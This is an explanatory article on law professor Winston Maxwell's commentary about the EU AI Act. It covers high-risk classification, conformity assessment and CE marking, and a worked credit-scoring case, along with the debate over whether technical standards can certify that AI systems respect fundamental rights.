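# Winston Maxwell on risk-based regulation and the design of the EU AI Act

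## Who Maxwell is and how the AI Act works

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, the European Parliament and the Council of member states adopted it in June 2024, and they amended it in July 2026. Its regulation is risk-based, so a company's duties grow with the harm its system could do. The Act imposes almost no duties for many AI systems and heavy duties for some, and it bans a few.

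Winston Maxwell, a law professor at the engineering school Télécom Paris, has commented on the Act since its first drafts. He has done some of this work with others, mainly Mélanie Gornet, also of Télécom Paris. It covers which uses of AI belong in the high-risk class, whether a product safety mark can show that a system respects fundamental rights, and how legislators should weigh a rule's costs against its benefits.

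Maxwell came to these questions from legal practice, having been a partner at Hogan Lovells and a member of the New York and Paris bars. He has a law degree from Cornell and a doctorate in economics from Télécom Paris. In 2019, according to Télécom Paris, he was lawyer of the year for both data protection law and telecommunications regulation in the Les Echos/Best Lawyer ranking. He now runs a research and teaching programme whose cases include facial recognition, credit scoring and the detection of money laundering. The French Academy of Technologies elected him as one of 18 new members in December 2025 (Institut Polytechnique de Paris, *Winston Maxwell, member of the French Academy of Technologies*, 2026).

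He is also a research fellow at CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation. According to CERRE's profile *Winston Maxwell*, he contributes to European standards on trustworthy AI in a working group of the committee that drafts technical standards for the Act, a process he also criticises.

### What the Act means by risk

Article 3 of the Act defines risk as the probability that a harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm, as worded in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's edition of the amended text. The definition includes no formula or threshold.

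Commentators usually sort the Act's rules into four levels, though the count is partly theirs. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, adapted the Commission's scheme into four categories, while European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) names only three for the original proposal. The four are these:

- Unacceptable risk: the Act bans the practice. Some forms of social scoring fall here. Since 2 December 2026 the ban also covers AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, if that is the system's purpose or if the provider has neglected reasonable safeguards.
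- High risk: the system is legal, but only if it meets a set of requirements.
- Limited risk: duties of transparency apply. Providers of systems that generate images or text, for example, must mark the output as artificial.
- Minimal risk: almost nothing applies, apart from voluntary codes of conduct and a light duty to support the AI literacy of staff.

The Act covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, in a separate chapter that sorts them by capability. Most of the Act's requirements, and most of the debate about it, concern the high-risk class.

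### Two ways into the high-risk class

The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two conditions that together make an AI system high-risk, though this is not the only way a system can qualify. The system must be a product, or the safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, toys or lifts. That law must also require the product to undergo a third-party conformity assessment.

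In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) narrowed what counts as a safety component. An AI system that serves only convenience, performance or quality control no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Presumably, software that detects a person standing between lift doors would count, and software that only shortens the wait for the lift would not.

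Annex I also has two sections. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in Section B, which include cars, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery. For these products, sector-specific laws are meant to impose the requirements on manufacturers.

An AI system can also be classed as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III. The annex names particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Maxwell is among those who have disputed the choice of uses.

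A system on the list is exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, it must do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A tool that sorts incoming loan documents into folders might qualify. The provider makes this judgement itself, documents it and registers the system in an EU database. But a listed system that profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, is always high-risk.

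Legislators judged the risk of each use in advance, when they wrote the list. A provider does not estimate a probability, multiply it by a severity and compare the result with a limit. The exemption only lets it argue that a borderline case should fall outside the list.

### What a high-risk system has to satisfy

The requirements are in Articles 8 to 15. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, treat risk management as a key element. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks and take measures to eliminate or reduce them. The other requirements cover the quality of the training and test data, technical documentation, automatic record keeping, information for the deployer, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires a quality management system, a written set of procedures for how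 the provider designs, tests and monitors what it sells.

The Act states these requirements in general terms. It sets no minimum accuracy score for a hiring tool and no maximum gap in error rates between men and women. Article 15 requires a system to be suitably accurate, but providers have to look elsewhere to find out what that means in practice.

### The product safety model

That vagueness is deliberate and predates the Act. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius traced much of the draft's wording to a 2008 decision that set a common framework for EU product safety laws. Lawyers call the system that grew out of that decision the New Legislative Framework.

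Under the CE marking system, the law sets goals called essential requirements, for example that a toy must not choke a small child. A harmonised standard then describes a technical way to meet the goal, such as a test for the size of loose parts. The manufacturer checks its product, signs a declaration that it conforms, and puts the CE mark on it. The product can then be sold anywhere in the EU. Before the mark existed, differences between national product rules hindered trade.

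Three private European associations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. The experts who draft them come from companies, research institutes and public bodies. For the AI Act, the Commission asked for standards on ten subjects that correspond to the high-risk requirements.

A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means it does not have to prove that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Using the standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't use it must show by other means that its solution is good enough. That is harder and costs more, and Gornet and Maxwell conclude that firms have little choice in practice.

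For some products the manufacturer's own check isn't enough, and a notified body has to assess them. These bodies are mostly private too. Gornet and Maxwell point out that private organisations therefore handle every step, from drafting standards to auditing, while the EU institutions only approve and supervise.

The CE mark is the provider's own statement that the system meets the Act's requirements and any other EU law that calls for the mark, not a certificate from a public authority. The AI Act newly extends this statement to the protection of fundamental rights, and Maxwell and Gornet have strongly questioned whether a technical standard can support that.

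### Who checks the system

Article 43 settles who carries out the conformity assessment, and the answer depends on how the system came to be high-risk.

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the provider assesses its own system for the uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which cover everything on the list except biometrics. It follows an internal control procedure that does not involve a notified body. Gornet and Maxwell write that the choice between self-assessment and third-party assessment depends partly on whether the provider has applied harmonised standards. That is true of biometrics and some products, but for points 2 to 8 the provider assesses itself whether or not it has applied them.

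Biometric systems, in point 1, have a stricter rule. If the provider has applied harmonised standards in full, or the "common specifications" that the Commission can issue as a substitute, it may choose between internal control and a notified body. It loses that choice, and must go to a notified body, in any of these situations:

- no harmonised standard exists and no common specifications are available;
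- a standard exists, but the provider has applied only part of it or none;
- common specifications exist, but the provider has not applied them;
- the EU published the standard with a restriction, in which case the notified body assesses only the restricted part.

The provider can normally choose any notified body. But if the system is for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or an EU institution, the public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place. Makers of face recognition have a strong reason to want standards, because an outside assessment is compulsory until standards or common specifications exist.

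AI systems in Section A products follow the assessment procedure in the product's own law, with the AI requirements added. A medical device maker, for example, goes through one assessment that covers both. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip third-party assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. The European Union's 2026 amendments clarify that the presence of high-risk AI does not by itself require a manufacturer to use a notified body. They also provide that when a system falls under both a Section A law and Annex III, the product law's procedure applies.

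The Commission can later extend notified-body assessment to points 2 to 8, but it must first consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

### One credit-scoring system, from classification to CE mark

Suppose a software company builds a system that estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default, and sells it to banks under its own name. The company is the provider and each bank is a deployer. A bank that built one for its own use would be both. The steps below follow the adopted text of the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), with the 2026 changes. The high-risk duties start to apply in December 2027.

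The company first classifies its system by intended purpose, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Point 5(b) of *Annex III*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or give them a credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. It doesn't cover systems that score only companies. Building the score into a larger product doesn't avoid the high-risk classification, because under the Commission's guidelines, as the law firm William Fry summarises them, one high-risk function makes the whole system high-risk. The exemption for harmless systems doesn't apply either, because it excludes profiling, and scoring a person's finances from personal data is profiling.

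The company then builds the system to meet the requirements. It works out who could be harmed and how, for instance applicants whom the model wrongly marks as bad risks because people like them are rare in the training data. It also checks the data for bias. If synthetic or anonymised data isn't enough for this, the company may process sensitive data such as ethnic origin for this purpose only, under strict safeguards, and must delete it afterwards. It designs the system to keep logs and to let a loan officer understand a score and overrule it. In written instructions, it explains to the bank how accurate the scores are and where they fail. A small company may use a simplified form for the technical documentation.

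The company then carries out the conformity assessment, using the internal control procedure because credit scoring is in point 5. It verifies that its quality management system satisfies Article 17, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that the system's design and the plan for monitoring it after sale match the documentation. If harmonised standards are available and the company has followed them, it can rely on the presumption of conformity. Otherwise, it has to make its own case that the system meets the requirements.

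When the company is satisfied, it draws up and signs an EU declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark, which for software can be digital, and registers itself and the system in the EU database. It may then sell the system to banks in every member state. The Act does not require anyone outside the company to look at the system before then. A market surveillance authority can demand the documentation and order corrections, but it normally does so after the system is on the market.

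The bank has its own duties. It must use the system according to the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and tell applicants that it is using it. For credit scoring and some other uses, even a private deployer must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. In it, the bank describes which groups the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them, and what human oversight and other measures it has planned. The bank then notifies the authority of the result. If its data protection impact assessment already contains some of this information, the bank may refer to that assessment or copy the relevant parts.

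The CE mark stays valid only while the system remains substantially the one the company assessed. Retraining the model every quarter on new repayment data doesn't count as a substantial modification if the company planned it from the start and documented the planned changes. An unplanned change that affects compliance is a substantial modification, and the company has to assess the system again. If the bank makes such a change or puts its own name on the system, it becomes the provider and takes over the provider's duties.

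## Which uses count as high-risk: Maxwell's comments on the drafts and on applying the law

Maxwell argued for special rules on AI in December 2021, eight months after the Commission published its proposal, in an interview with the journalist Sophy Caulier, *AI Act: how Europe wants to regulate machines* (2021). He said that many laws already applied to AI, including data protection law and the sector rules for medical devices, finance and cars. He justified a new law on the grounds that machine learning fails differently from older software.

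Programmers write traditional software to a precise specification. The same inputs should always give the same output, and if they don't, there is a bug. A machine-learning model works out its own rules from large amounts of data, and its answers are right most of the time. It may rely on a correlation that holds in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Maxwell concluded that some risk of error is unavoidable, and that the models are also hard to understand. (His contrast is a little loose, because many trained models also give the same output for the same input. What they lack is a full specification against which someone could check that output.)

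His example was the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an autonomous Uber car killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road with a bicycle, away from any crosswalk. By Maxwell's account, the car's image recognition had learned that people usually cross near crosswalks, so it classified the pedestrian as a vehicle until the last second and the car did not brake in time. The driver supposed to supervise the system wasn't paying attention, a common problem known as automation complacency.

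In this account, the human safeguard failed along with the model, so the crash shows the need to check the software and its supervisor together more than it shows that models make mistakes. Maxwell proposed surrounding such models with safeguards, for example by combining machine learning with rule-based software. Article 14 of the adopted Act has a similar aim. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the output.

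But the Act barely applies to cars, his main example, because they are in Section B of Annex I and their AI requirements have to come from vehicle law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, did add an article on testing Section B products in real conditions. Member states may allow these tests if the developer agrees a test plan with the authorities and national rules make clear who is accountable.

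### A list with gaps

In 2021 Maxwell called defining a high-risk system the first challenge, and he expected the list of uses to keep growing. He was more critical in April 2022, saying in CERRE's *Introducing Winston Maxwell* (2022) that any list would inevitably miss some applications and would lag behind the technology even with regular updates.

*Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) notes that the draft already let the Commission adjust the list of high-risk uses. Under Article 7 of the adopted Act, the Commission can still add a use without a new law, but only if the use falls within one of the eight areas of Annex III and poses a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Article 112 requires the Commission to review the list every year. Adding a new area requires Parliament and the Council to amend the Act. An AI companion app that made lonely users more isolated would presumably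 fit none of the eight areas, so the Commission couldn't add it on its own, however strong the evidence of harm.

The Act has already had one lag of the kind Maxwell predicted, though in its list of banned practices and not in Annex III. Legislators banned AI systems for non-consensual sexual images only in July 2026, two years after they adopted the Act. The European Parliament and Council gave the widespread use of such systems since 2024 as a reason for the ban. Once proposed, the amendment passed fairly quickly. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025 and the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026.

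There are good reasons to accept some gaps in a list. A company can check a list before it builds anything, whereas with an open test, such as "likely to cause serious harm", it has to guess how a regulator will read it. A list also limits how much the law covers. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that the Commission expected no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk, an estimate meant to answer critics who feared overregulation. The Commission would have struggled to make such an estimate for an open test.

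The exemption in Article 6(3) addresses the opposite problem, a list that covers harmless systems. It also creates gaps, because providers decide whether their own systems qualify. Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act*, calls the assessment behind that decision "fairly rudimentary". Authorities can, however, ask to see the assessment. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form for exempt systems but kept the duty to register.

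The rule on profiling, a term the Act takes from the GDPR, prevents the most worrying use of the exemption. A system that ranks job applicants by predicted performance remains high-risk even if its provider describes the ranking as only preparation for a human decision.

### What counts as AI

Maxwell also objected in 2022 that the draft covered far more than machine learning. It included rule-based decision trees and statistical methods that had existed for decades, which some people call "good old-fashioned AI".

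The draft defined an AI system as software developed with one of the techniques in an annex and able to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions for human-defined objectives. The annex listed machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and statistical approaches. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021), from the Deggendorf Institute of Technology in Germany, went further than Maxwell and argued that this definition classified almost all software as AI.

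The breadth of the definition may have mattered less than these critics thought. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019), in a version revised after the proposal, calls the term AI an "empty shell" in the draft, because the annexes largely determined what was regulated. An old statistical formula for forecasting ice-cream sales might have counted as AI, but it wasn't on the high-risk list, so the draft placed almost no obligations on it. The definition mattered for older software with a listed use, such as a credit-scoring program that a bank had run in much the same way for thirty years.

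In *Reading the Drafts of the AI Act with a Technical Lens*, Tiphaine Viard, Mélanie Gornet and Maxwell (2023) compared the Commission's, Council's and Parliament's versions concept by concept, mainly for computer scientists and data analysts. They attributed part of the difficulty to the term "artificial intelligence", which people use for foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks), optimisation routines and rule-based models alike. They also read the differences between the versions as a sign of what each institution was pushing for.

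The adopted Article 3(1) drops the list of techniques. An AI system is now a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to. Inference is the main feature that separates AI systems from other software. Recital 12, which explains the definition, excludes systems that only execute rules written entirely by people.

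That meets part of Maxwell's objection. A decision tree that an official writes by hand should now fall outside the Act. But the same recital includes logic- and knowledge-based systems that draw inferences from encoded knowledge, and Article 10 still has a rule for high-risk systems that don't involve training a model. The definition also has no exception for older methods, so a statistical credit score whose weights come from past repayment data is probably still an AI system.

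Maxwell's positions here are in tension. If the law exists because machine learning is unpredictable, it shouldn't cover hand-written rules. Yet he also told CERRE that AI is just software and that "it's what you do with the software that counts". On that view the technique shouldn't matter much, since a hand-written rule that wrongly refuses someone housing benefit does as much harm as a learned one. He could answer that existing law can deal with rules anyone can read, and that only learned rules need new law. That seems right in many cases, but a program with ten thousand hand-written rules is also hard to read.

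### Ethics principles as legal requirements

Maxwell thought the draft needed more work on ethics and human rights. He proposed that the risk assessment for a high-risk system address each principle in the 2019 guidelines of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission had set up. These non-binding guidelines cover human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability.

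Legislators did not adopt this proposal. Article 9 requires providers to assess risks to health, safety and fundamental rights rather than go through the guidelines one by one. The Act still makes several of the principles binding through separate requirements for oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency. Environmental well-being is the least protected and appears mainly in voluntary codes of conduct.

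Maxwell's version might not have changed much in practice. In *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a doctoral thesis that Maxwell supervised, Gornet (2025) finds that the expert group influenced the Act, but that principles such as fairness are hard to turn into technical requirements. A duty to address fairness would require a provider to write something under that heading, but would not set a limit on the difference in error rates between two groups.

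### High risk under two laws

The GDPR requires an impact assessment for high-risk processing of personal data, and the draft Act required a risk assessment for high-risk AI. Maxwell complained in 2022 that the two laws defined high risk differently and kept their assessments separate. He wanted any use of AI that was high-risk under the GDPR to be high-risk under the Act too, and the GDPR assessment to feed into the Act's.

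The adopted Act does not include his rule on classification. The GDPR has an open test of whether the processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, while the Act uses lists. A large dating app that uses AI to match people based partly on their sexual orientation would probably need a data protection impact assessment, but it would not be high-risk under the Act because matchmaking isn't in Annex III.

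His rule would have closed that gap and solved much of the problem of the list falling out of date. But it would also have greatly increased companies' obligations. The GDPR requires the dating company to carry out an assessment and adopt suitable safeguards. A high-risk classification under the Act would add technical documentation, a quality management system, a conformity assessment and a CE mark. The high-risk class would presumably also have grown well beyond the Commission's estimate.

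Timing is also a problem, because a provider has to classify its AI system before it has any customers. The organisation that decides how to use personal data carries out the GDPR assessment, and for a purchased system that is usually the deployer. If that assessment settled the classification, the provider might learn that its product was high-risk only after selling it.

Maxwell got part of what he wanted on linking the assessments. Under Article 26(9), deployers carrying out a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR use the information that the provider must supply with a high-risk system. Maxwell had proposed that information flow the other way, from the GDPR's paperwork to the Act's. The Act's approach suits the order of events, since the provider finishes its work first.

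Article 27(4) moves toward Maxwell's position, but it concerns the fundamental rights impact assessment, which was not in the draft he was discussing. Under the 2024 text, this assessment was to complement the data protection assessment where the two overlapped. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council gave deployers the option to refer to the data protection assessment or copy from it, and told the Commission's AI Office to design a questionnaire that allows for this.

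This saves work without giving the two laws the same definition of high risk. Maxwell evidently still considered the matter open. Télécom Paris lists a July 2024 article of his on how to make the AI Act and the GDPR fully compatible, and CNRS, the French national research centre, lists a talk in which he presented them as two visions of AI regulation in tension.

### Assessing the use and not only the product

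Of the Act's provisions, the fundamental rights impact assessment comes closest to Maxwell's view that how software is used matters most. A provider can test a system that predicts welfare fraud, but it can't know whether a particular city will use it to choose files for a friendly phone call or to stop payments, whereas the city does know.

Gill-Pedro calls the assessment one of the most contested parts of the negotiations. The Commission left it out of its proposal, to the dismay of civil society groups. Parliament then proposed it for every deployer of a high-risk system, and the member states resisted. The compromise requires it of public bodies and of private companies that provide public services, score credit, or price life and health insurance. A private employer that uses AI to reject job applicants does not have to carry it out, although hiring is on the high-risk list.

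Critics have objected that the final version doesn't require meaningful consultation of the people affected, and scholars still disagree about the right method.

Gill-Pedro argues that the assessment gives public authorities more power than it seems to. The Act fully harmonises the duties of providers, so a member state can add very little to them. For deployers, he argues, it sets only a minimum, so a city could carry out a much deeper assessment than Article 27 requires, or decide not to use a system at all, and the provider could not challenge that decision under EU rules on free movement. He compares such a decision to national rules on how shops sell goods, which the EU's Court of Justice has treated differently from rules on the goods themselves. If he is right, a CE mark allows a provider to put its system on the market but does not entitle it to a sale to any particular public authority.

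Much then depends on whether authorities take the exercise seriously. Maxwell seems to share that concern. According to Télécom Paris, he called in February 2025 for a real risk management policy for AI in public services.

### Rules for models with no fixed use

Maxwell made his remark about use in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when the proposal was almost entirely about uses. Large language models made that focus harder to sustain, because the same model can write a poem, screen a job applicant and explain a tax form, and its developer doesn't choose which of these people use it for.

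By December 2023 the negotiations had stalled over foundation models. According to Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on such models, Parliament wanted binding requirements and the Commission proposed two tiers. In the Council, the Spanish presidency also favoured two tiers, but France, Germany and Italy wanted "mandatory self-regulation" with minimal requirements.

Supporters of the lighter approach argued that the law regulates other products only at the level of the system that reaches the user, never at the level of the model. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found this unconvincing in *Protect the EU AI Act* because companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models. A model that customers pay for looks much like a product. Starting with the model also makes practical sense, because hundreds of companies may build on it and most of them can't inspect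 or repair it.

The final Act regulates general-purpose models directly and defines them by their generality and their ability to perform many different tasks competently, without reference to a particular use. All providers of such models have duties on documentation and copyright, with some relief for open-source models. Providers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10^25 computing operations to train the model, regardless of how people use it.

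So Maxwell's principle does not describe this chapter, but it still describes what happens when someone puts a model to use. If a recruitment firm turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must meet all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Since July 2026, Article 25 has specified that the chatbot's original provider must give the firm adequate technical documentation, a list of known limitations, and access for testing. The original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and many providers will presumably include this restriction in their terms.

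### When the rules apply

No provider has to meet the high-risk requirements yet. They were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026, but the omnibus postponed them six days before that date. The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The omnibus also postponed deployers' duties, including the fundamental rights impact assessment, along with the high-risk requirements.

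| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First bans | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged, but generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| Bans on AI systems for non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |
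| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The omnibus also reopened the question of how the Act should fit with older product laws. In 2021 Maxwell praised the draft for leaving the testing of medical devices and similar products to their sectors' own rules, which he said avoided duplication, but manufacturers evidently still saw some. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reports that one round of talks collapsed mainly over machinery and medical devices.

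Machinery then moved to Section B, and medical devices stayed in Section A. For products in Section A, the Commission must decide by August 2027 where a sector's own law already protects people at least as well as a requirement of the Act, and it may then limit that requirement. This is close to what Maxwell described in 2021. Equivalence will be hard to judge, because a medical device law may be stricter than the Act on patient safety but barely cover discrimination.

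The delay also increases the number of systems that may never have to comply. A provider that lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before the high-risk rules start to apply can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A company that first sells a hiring tool to private employers in November 2027 could still be selling it years later with no conformity assessment and no CE mark. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline.

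## Can a CE mark show that an AI system respects fundamental rights?

When a provider puts the CE mark on a high-risk AI system, it declares, among other things, that it has dealt with the risks to fundamental rights. Gornet and Maxwell argued in July 2024, the month the EU published the Act, that the mark can't support that claim. In their view, a technical standard can help a company protect people's rights, for instance by providing a common way to measure error rates, but it can't be used to certify that the company has protected them.

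EU product law offers little precedent for using a CE mark to show respect for fundamental rights. The 2012 regulation on European standardisation lists health, safety and environmental protection among the things a technical specification may cover, and doesn't mention rights. The Commission's request for AI Act standards doesn't include one on fundamental rights either. Those standards address rights indirectly, through subjects such as risk management and data quality.

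### How a voluntary standard becomes law

Gornet and Maxwell start with the legal weight of harmonised standards, because the more weight they carry, the more it matters who writes them. That weight comes from the presumption of conformity. The European Commission explains that under this presumption, public authorities have to show that a product does not conform. An Advocate General, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, wrote in 2023 that no manufacturer would take the commercial risk of doing without the presumption.

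Three of the Court's cases support this part of the argument. Gornet and Maxwell cite *Fra.bo* (2012) to show that a standard can be compulsory in practice when every other route costs more and takes longer. A private German body wrote the standard in that case, for copper pipe fittings, so the case supports their point about harmonised standards only by analogy. *James Elliott* (2016) supports the point more directly. The Court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and it stressed how much control the Commission has over them.

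In *Public.Resource.Org* (March 2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for the text of four harmonised standards, which the standards bodies sell. The Commission refused in order to protect those bodies' commercial interests. The Court ruled for the non-profits, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure because people may need a standard to check whether a product complies with the law. It did not rule on the standards bodies' copyright.

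The Commission reads these rulings narrowly. In reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry in February 2026, it wrote that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal publishes a reference to it. On that reading, the rulings give nobody a right to see drafts or meeting minutes. Outsiders can comment on a draft during a public enquiry, but they can't find out who argued for which clause.

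### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in 2021. Gornet and Maxwell doubt that such a body can legitimately decide matters of rights. Industry is the largest group in international standardisation, the people AI systems affect have no role, and the experts know technology better than law. About a third of CEN's publications come from ISO, the main international standards body, where consumer and worker associations have no official right to take part.

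The evidence since then is mixed. According to the Commission, a survey of JTC 21 in March 2025 found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of its members. A small-business association leads the working group for the standards on risk and quality management. The Commission also rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on AI management systems, as a way to meet Article 17 because it uses a different concept of risk and has a different purpose.

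But the survey counts each expert equally, no matter how much time they can give, so it doesn't measure influence. Gornet interviewed JTC 21 experts for her 2025 doctoral thesis and found that those from large companies tend to work in teams, because their employers have the resources. Academics and civil society experts struggled to find the time and money to take part.

It's also hard for outsiders to check who sits on the committee, because its online platform shows which national standards body appointed an expert but not who employs them. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about this and about the dominance of large companies. In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews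 the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

Gornet and Maxwell also point out that neither Parliament nor the member states can veto a standard. Both can object formally, however, once the Official Journal has published the standard's reference. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw that reference.

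A more open and better balanced committee would answer some of these objections, but not Gornet and Maxwell's main one, that a judge has to decide whether a system violates someone's rights because it depends on the circumstances. For example, a rate of wrong matches that is tolerable at an office door with a guard beside it may be too high for a police search, where a match can lead to an arrest.

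### Two face recognition systems

Their main example comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition systems and has compared several ways to measure their fairness. Such a system can compare two photographs to decide whether they show the same person. Its false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people in which it wrongly decides they are the same person. This rate can vary by ethnicity or gender.

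In an invented example, system A has a false match rate of 0.1% for three groups and 0.5% for a fourth, while system B has a rate of 0.2% for all four. If each system makes 100,000 comparisons between different people in each group, both produce 800 false matches in total. A produces 100 in each of the first three groups and 500 in the fourth, while B produces 200 in each group.

A standard could limit the average of the four rates to 0.25%, or limit the ratio of the worst rate to the best to 2. System C is a version of A that its provider has deliberately made less accurate for the first three groups.

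| System | Rates for the four groups | Average | Worst rate ÷ best rate | Average at most 0.25% | Ratio at most 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.5% | 0.2% | 5 | pass | fail |
| B | 0.2%, 0.2%, 0.2%, 0.2% | 0.2% | 1 | pass | pass |
| C | 0.25%, 0.25%, 0.25%, 0.5% | 0.31% | 2 | fail | pass |

No limit on the average can separate A from B, because averaging hides the fourth group's problem. Both pass a limit of 0.25% and fail a limit of 0.15%. If the standard used this measure, the provider of A would be presumed to conform, and an authority worried about the fourth group would have to prove otherwise.

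The ratio reveals the problem, but C passes even though it is worse than A for three groups and no better for the fourth. The ratio is also unstable, as Gornet and Maxwell point out. With only 10,000 comparisons per group, A would make about 10 false matches in each of its best groups. If one of those groups had only 6 by chance, the ratio would rise from 5 to more than 8 with no change in the system.

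B isn't obviously the fairer choice, because three of the four groups are better off with A. If the fourth group accounts for only 2% of comparisons, A's overall false match rate is about 0.11%, roughly half of B's. Someone who wants the fewest wrongful accusations would choose A, while someone who thinks no group should bear five times the risk of another would choose B. An engineer can calculate these figures, but choosing which one to use as the test for whether a product may be sold is a judgement about fairness.

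Even choosing to count false matches is a judgement. A system can also fail to recognise the right person, which might leave a traveller stuck at an automatic gate. For a given system, a stricter match setting reduces false matches but increases these failures. Police and airports may reasonably want different settings.

Gornet and Maxwell's other example is COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. It penalised African-Americans by one definition of fairness and was fair by another. When measured reoffending rates differ between groups, an imperfect score generally can't satisfy both definitions.

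### Is every threshold a mistake?

Gornet and Maxwell conclude from examples like these that a standard may define terms, list measures, describe procedures for managing risk or assessing the impact on rights, and specify what a company's ethics officer should know. It should not specify which definition of fairness applies to a particular use, how much unfairness is acceptable, or how much accuracy a provider should give up for fairness. They think a numerical limit would amount to a permitted level of discrimination, and that companies would stop improving once they were "fair enough".

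They also argue, less convincingly, that thresholds are technically almost impossible for AI because its behaviour is probabilistic and depends on the situation. Yet they acknowledge that product standards can limit the error rate of a machine's safety component, and NIST already ranks face recognition systems by error rate. A standard can also require tests on blurred street footage, since results from passport photographs may be a poor guide to how well a system works on it.

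The reason based on values is stronger, though passing a threshold doesn't have to count as permission. US agencies have used a "four-fifths rule" for hiring since 1978. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's, they generally treat that as evidence of discrimination. An employer that stays above 80% can still lose in court. A European standard could set a similar limit on the ratio and require providers that fall below it to explain themselves.

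Passing the four-fifths rule proves very little, but a provider that meets a harmonised standard benefits from a presumption of conformity with the legal requirement. If a harmonised standard included the rule, a test that serves only as a warning sign could become the safe harbour that Gornet and Maxwell fear. The Commission can publish a standard with a restriction, so it could perhaps withhold the presumption from the clause containing the rule.

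The presumption is also limited to the AI Act's requirements, so a job applicant rejected by a CE-marked system could still sue for discrimination under general equality law. Gornet and Maxwell's remaining worry is how the public understands the mark. Consumers often take it as a guarantee of quality or official approval, but it has appeared on seriously defective breast implants and glucose monitors. Bias in an AI system may be harder to notice than a ruptured implant, because someone turned down for a loan would probably never find out why.

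### Who decides if the standard doesn't

Gornet and Maxwell want regulators and judges, not standards, to decide what is acceptable. But for most uses on the high-risk list, providers assess themselves, and a judge gets involved only if somebody sues, perhaps years later. Until then the provider decides, and it has even less democratic legitimacy than a standards committee. Gornet and Maxwell themselves question whether a provider should judge its product's risk to rights without outside oversight, but keeping thresholds out of standards leaves the provider with more of that judgement to make. This seems to be the main weakness in their position.

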